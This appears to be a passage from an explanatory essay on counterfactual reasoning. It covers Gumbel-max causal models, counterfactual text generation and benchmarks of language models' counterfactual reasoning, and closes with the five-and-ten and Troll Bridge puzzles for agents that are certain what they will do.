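His reply works for some of the servers. If B fails and leaves the fault exactly as it was, the engineers can apply A next. Over many such servers, A would work 40% of the time under the monotonic model, 70% under the independent model, and always under the third. This test can distinguish models that the randomised trials could not.

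When the relevant factor never recurs, as with the photon that decides how Susan's coin lands, no test could favour one model over another, and Dawid seems right that the data don't support a precise answer. He is also right that averages are enough for choosing how to repair the next server. But anyone who needs an answer about the past, such as a court deciding whether proper care would have prevented a patient's injury, can still report the range of answers the data allow instead of picking one number from it.

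### Gumbel-max models

Monotonicity gives a single answer when there are two actions and two outcomes, but a patient can end up in many different states. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows what can go wrong when there are more than two outcomes. The table gives the probabilities of four outcomes under two actions.

| Outcome | Action taken | Other action |
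|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

You could produce these probabilities by laying the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picking a random point. Suppose the result was outcome 2, so the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, the same point gives outcome 3 if the outcomes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. No data favour either order, but outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the other action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

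Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude such answers. If you observed outcome i, the other action could have led to a different outcome j only if it multiplies the probability of j by more than that of i. Here the other action multiplies the probability of outcome 2 by 1 and that of outcome 4 by 2.5, so the result would have been either 2 or 4. With two actions and two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity, so it would give 0.4 for the server.

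Their model satisfies the condition by giving each outcome j its own random number gⱼ, drawn from a distribution called the standard Gumbel. The outcome is whichever j has the highest value of

log P(j | action) + gⱼ.

This reproduces the right probabilities for each action. To infer the background factors, you can draw many sets of random numbers and keep only those that would have produced the observed outcome. For each set you keep, you then switch to the other action's probabilities and see which outcome comes out highest. In the example above, the result would still have been outcome 2 with probability of about 0.77, and outcome 4 with probability of about 0.23. These numbers depend on the choice of the Gumbel model, and other models that fit the same data equally well could give different ones.

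Oberst and Sontag tested the method on a simulation of patients with sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. They generated 1,000 patient histories with a good treatment policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and trained a new policy on the remaining data. Standard off-policy evaluation rated the new policy above the old one, but the new policy did much worse when they ran it in the simulator.

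The Gumbel-max estimate of the new policy's average reward was also too optimistic, which isn't surprising because a model's answers for individual patients must average to its ordinary forecast. In the monotonic server model, A would fix all of the half that B fixes and 40% of the other half, which averages 0.7. The individual answers were useful because they showed the researchers which cases to examine. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, which the model couldn't detect.

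### Counterfactual text from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) make these draws with the Gumbel-max method, which lets them change an earlier token, such as the name of a story's heroine, and generate the rest with the same random numbers. If the model rewrote the story with new random numbers, some of the differences would be due to chance. The researchers used this method to look for biases in a model's picture of the world.

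In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues apply the method to text that already exists. They infer random numbers that could have produced the text, then use them to generate what an altered version of the model would have written. In one experiment, they edited the language model GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. On 500 sentences that began with the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, this edit and a similar one about koalas changed the text by about 10–15%, though they should have changed almost nothing. For 75 sentences that originally placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome and the rest kept it in Paris.

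Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree about the effects of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. They defend the Gumbel choice as simple and long used in research on how people choose. If a program drew its tokens by the Gumbel-max method and stored the random numbers, replaying them shows what that program would have written. If it drew them another way, the inferred numbers describe a process that never took place, and the answer's reliability depends on how good the Gumbel assumption is.

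*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) infers background factors from the meaning of an agent's action rather than its exact tokens, because a token-level mechanism does not account for meaning. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to generate alternative versions of student writing and to control how closely they resemble the original.

### Tests of language models and agents

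In these methods, researchers replay a model's random choices from outside. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) found in *Counterfactual reasoning* that language models can carry out the three steps themselves in a simple synthetic task. The model sees a noisy data point and has to predict what a different input would have produced with the same noise. It succeeds by inferring the noise from the data point and reusing it.

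Harder problems gave worse results. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses short programs with a hidden random number r. In one of them, r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If the input x is at most 15, the output is r − x. If x is above 15, the output is x + r when r is below 5 and r · x otherwise. The model is told that the program returned −4 for an input of 10, and is asked what it would have returned for 20. The model must infer that r was 6, then change the input to get 120. A second version of each problem reveals r, so the model only has to run the code.

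Accuracy was 25–40% lower when r was hidden, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet. Some problems have several correct answers because more than one value of r fits the observation. The table gives the percentage of problems on which a model found all the correct answers and no incorrect ones.

| Model | Simple if-else | Longer if-else | Several hidden numbers | While loops |
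|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on worked solutions | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

The models mostly went wrong at the first step. Some tried every possible value of the hidden number, some assumed a convenient value, and others got lost in unnecessary cases. The last two rows show a small model after training only on simple if-else programs. Training it to copy a stronger model's worked solutions helped on similar programs but not on while loops. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, improved all four scores, and the gains carried over to word problems.

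In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded each explanation on whether it stated its causal links clearly and covered the mechanisms and uncertainties the question required. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude-Opus-4.7 at 59.11. The lowest score was 51.99. Because the questions have no single correct outcome, the scores measure the quality of the explanations and don't show whether a model's confidence in a counterfactual is justified.

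Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, tested the full procedure on an agent that acts on its surroundings. A user describes how to set up a mobile phone network, a language model turns the description into settings, the network runs, and the model writes a report. The user then asks what the report would have been if the request had been different. To answer, the researchers replay the agent's stored random numbers. They can't do this for the phone network, so they train a neural network to estimate the phone network's background factors from what happened, which is an approximate form of conditionalisation.

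The "real" network was a detailed simulation, so the researchers could find the true answer by running it again with the same random seed. In each of 100 cases, a language model picked which of three methods had produced the report closest to the truth. It picked the report based on inferred background factors in 92 cases, the report from a fresh run of the real network in 8, and the report from a fresh run of the simplified simulator that the inference method used in none. The average error in predicted data speed was 0.15 with inference, 0.28 with a fresh run of the real network and 0.33 with a fresh run of the simulator. The user wanted to know what the new request would have produced under the conditions of the original episode, and a fresh run shows only what that request tends to produce.

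Farzaneh and colleagues also produce sets of reports that contain an acceptable answer with a probability the user chooses in advance. Calibrating these sets requires past episodes whose true counterfactual outcomes are known. A simulation can supply such episodes, but a real network can't, because it can't be run again with the same random events. Their simplified simulator had much the same structure as the network it imitated, so the results don't show how well the method would work if the structural model were wrong.

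### Agents that are certain what they will do

All these systems look back at an action they have already taken. An agent choosing what to do may also need to score an action it is certain it won't take. If its credence that it will take action A is 0, the ratio P(A & C) / P(A) is undefined, and so is the evidential value of A. Off-policy evaluation has the same problem, because calculating the weight for an action that the old policy never chose would require dividing by zero.

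The five-and-ten problem shows how this can lead to a bad choice. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has a description of its own program and chooses by looking for proofs about how much each action would earn. Let S be the claim "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Suppose the agent takes the $5 if it proves S.

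1. Suppose S is provable. The agent will then find the proof and take the $5.
2. In that case, S is true. The agent does get $5, and the claim about the $10 is true because it doesn't take the $10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this, because it knows how its program works.
4. By Löb's theorem, a logical system of this kind that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore proves S and takes the $5.

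The agent has made no logical error, and it never finds out what would have happened if it had taken the $10. A program that searched for proofs in a different order might avoid the mistake, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

A structural causal model avoids dividing by zero because you replace the equation for the action instead of conditionalising on it. Taking the $10 then leads to $10, even if the agent is certain it won't take it. But this agent also knows its own program, and mathematics determines the program's output. It is mathematically impossible for the same program to give a different output, and an ordinary causal model doesn't specify what would follow if it did.

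A common remedy is exploration, where the agent occasionally takes an action it rates lower. Every action then has a positive probability, and the agent eventually sees what happens when it takes the $10. If it keeps exploring 1% of the time after learning to prefer the $10, it loses an average of 5 cents per choice. If the other action would destroy equipment worth $1,000,000, the same rate of exploration costs an average of $10,000 per choice.

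An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploration. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses an example called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason. If random exploration counts as a bad reason, the agent sees the bridge blow up whenever it crosses to explore. It concludes that crossing is dangerous and never crosses deliberately, though it could have done so safely.

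Demski distinguishes the counterfactuals of ordinary speech from those an agent needs to make choices. He thinks ordinary counterfactuals are conditional probabilities from another point of view, such as your own at an earlier time or that of a reasonable outsider. On this view, "If it had rained, we wouldn't have come" describes what you would have expected before you set out. The story of Jim's investment counts against using your own earlier beliefs. Using them also doesn't help an agent that was certain of its choice from the start, because it has no earlier beliefs on which the other action was possible.

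For Demski, decision-theoretic counterfactuals are the values an agent uses to rank its actions, and they must be defined even for actions it knows it won't take. He thinks they should almost always match the evidential values but shouldn't respond to the same kinds of reasoning. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 shouldn't lower the value of taking it. He would also like an agent's credence in a counterfactual to equal its credence in the outcome under the corresponding supposition, but admits that this may be untenable, given the triviality proofs against Stalnaker's Thesis.

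Critics can object that these problems arise only for agents that reason by strict proof from perfectly consistent beliefs, which no real agent has. Demski replies that proof-based agents are simplified models, and that Troll Bridge also affects agents that use probabilities if their expectations respect logic. Even if he is right, his requirement that the values almost always match the evidential ones doesn't determine the value of an action the agent is certain it won't take, because such an action has no evidential value.
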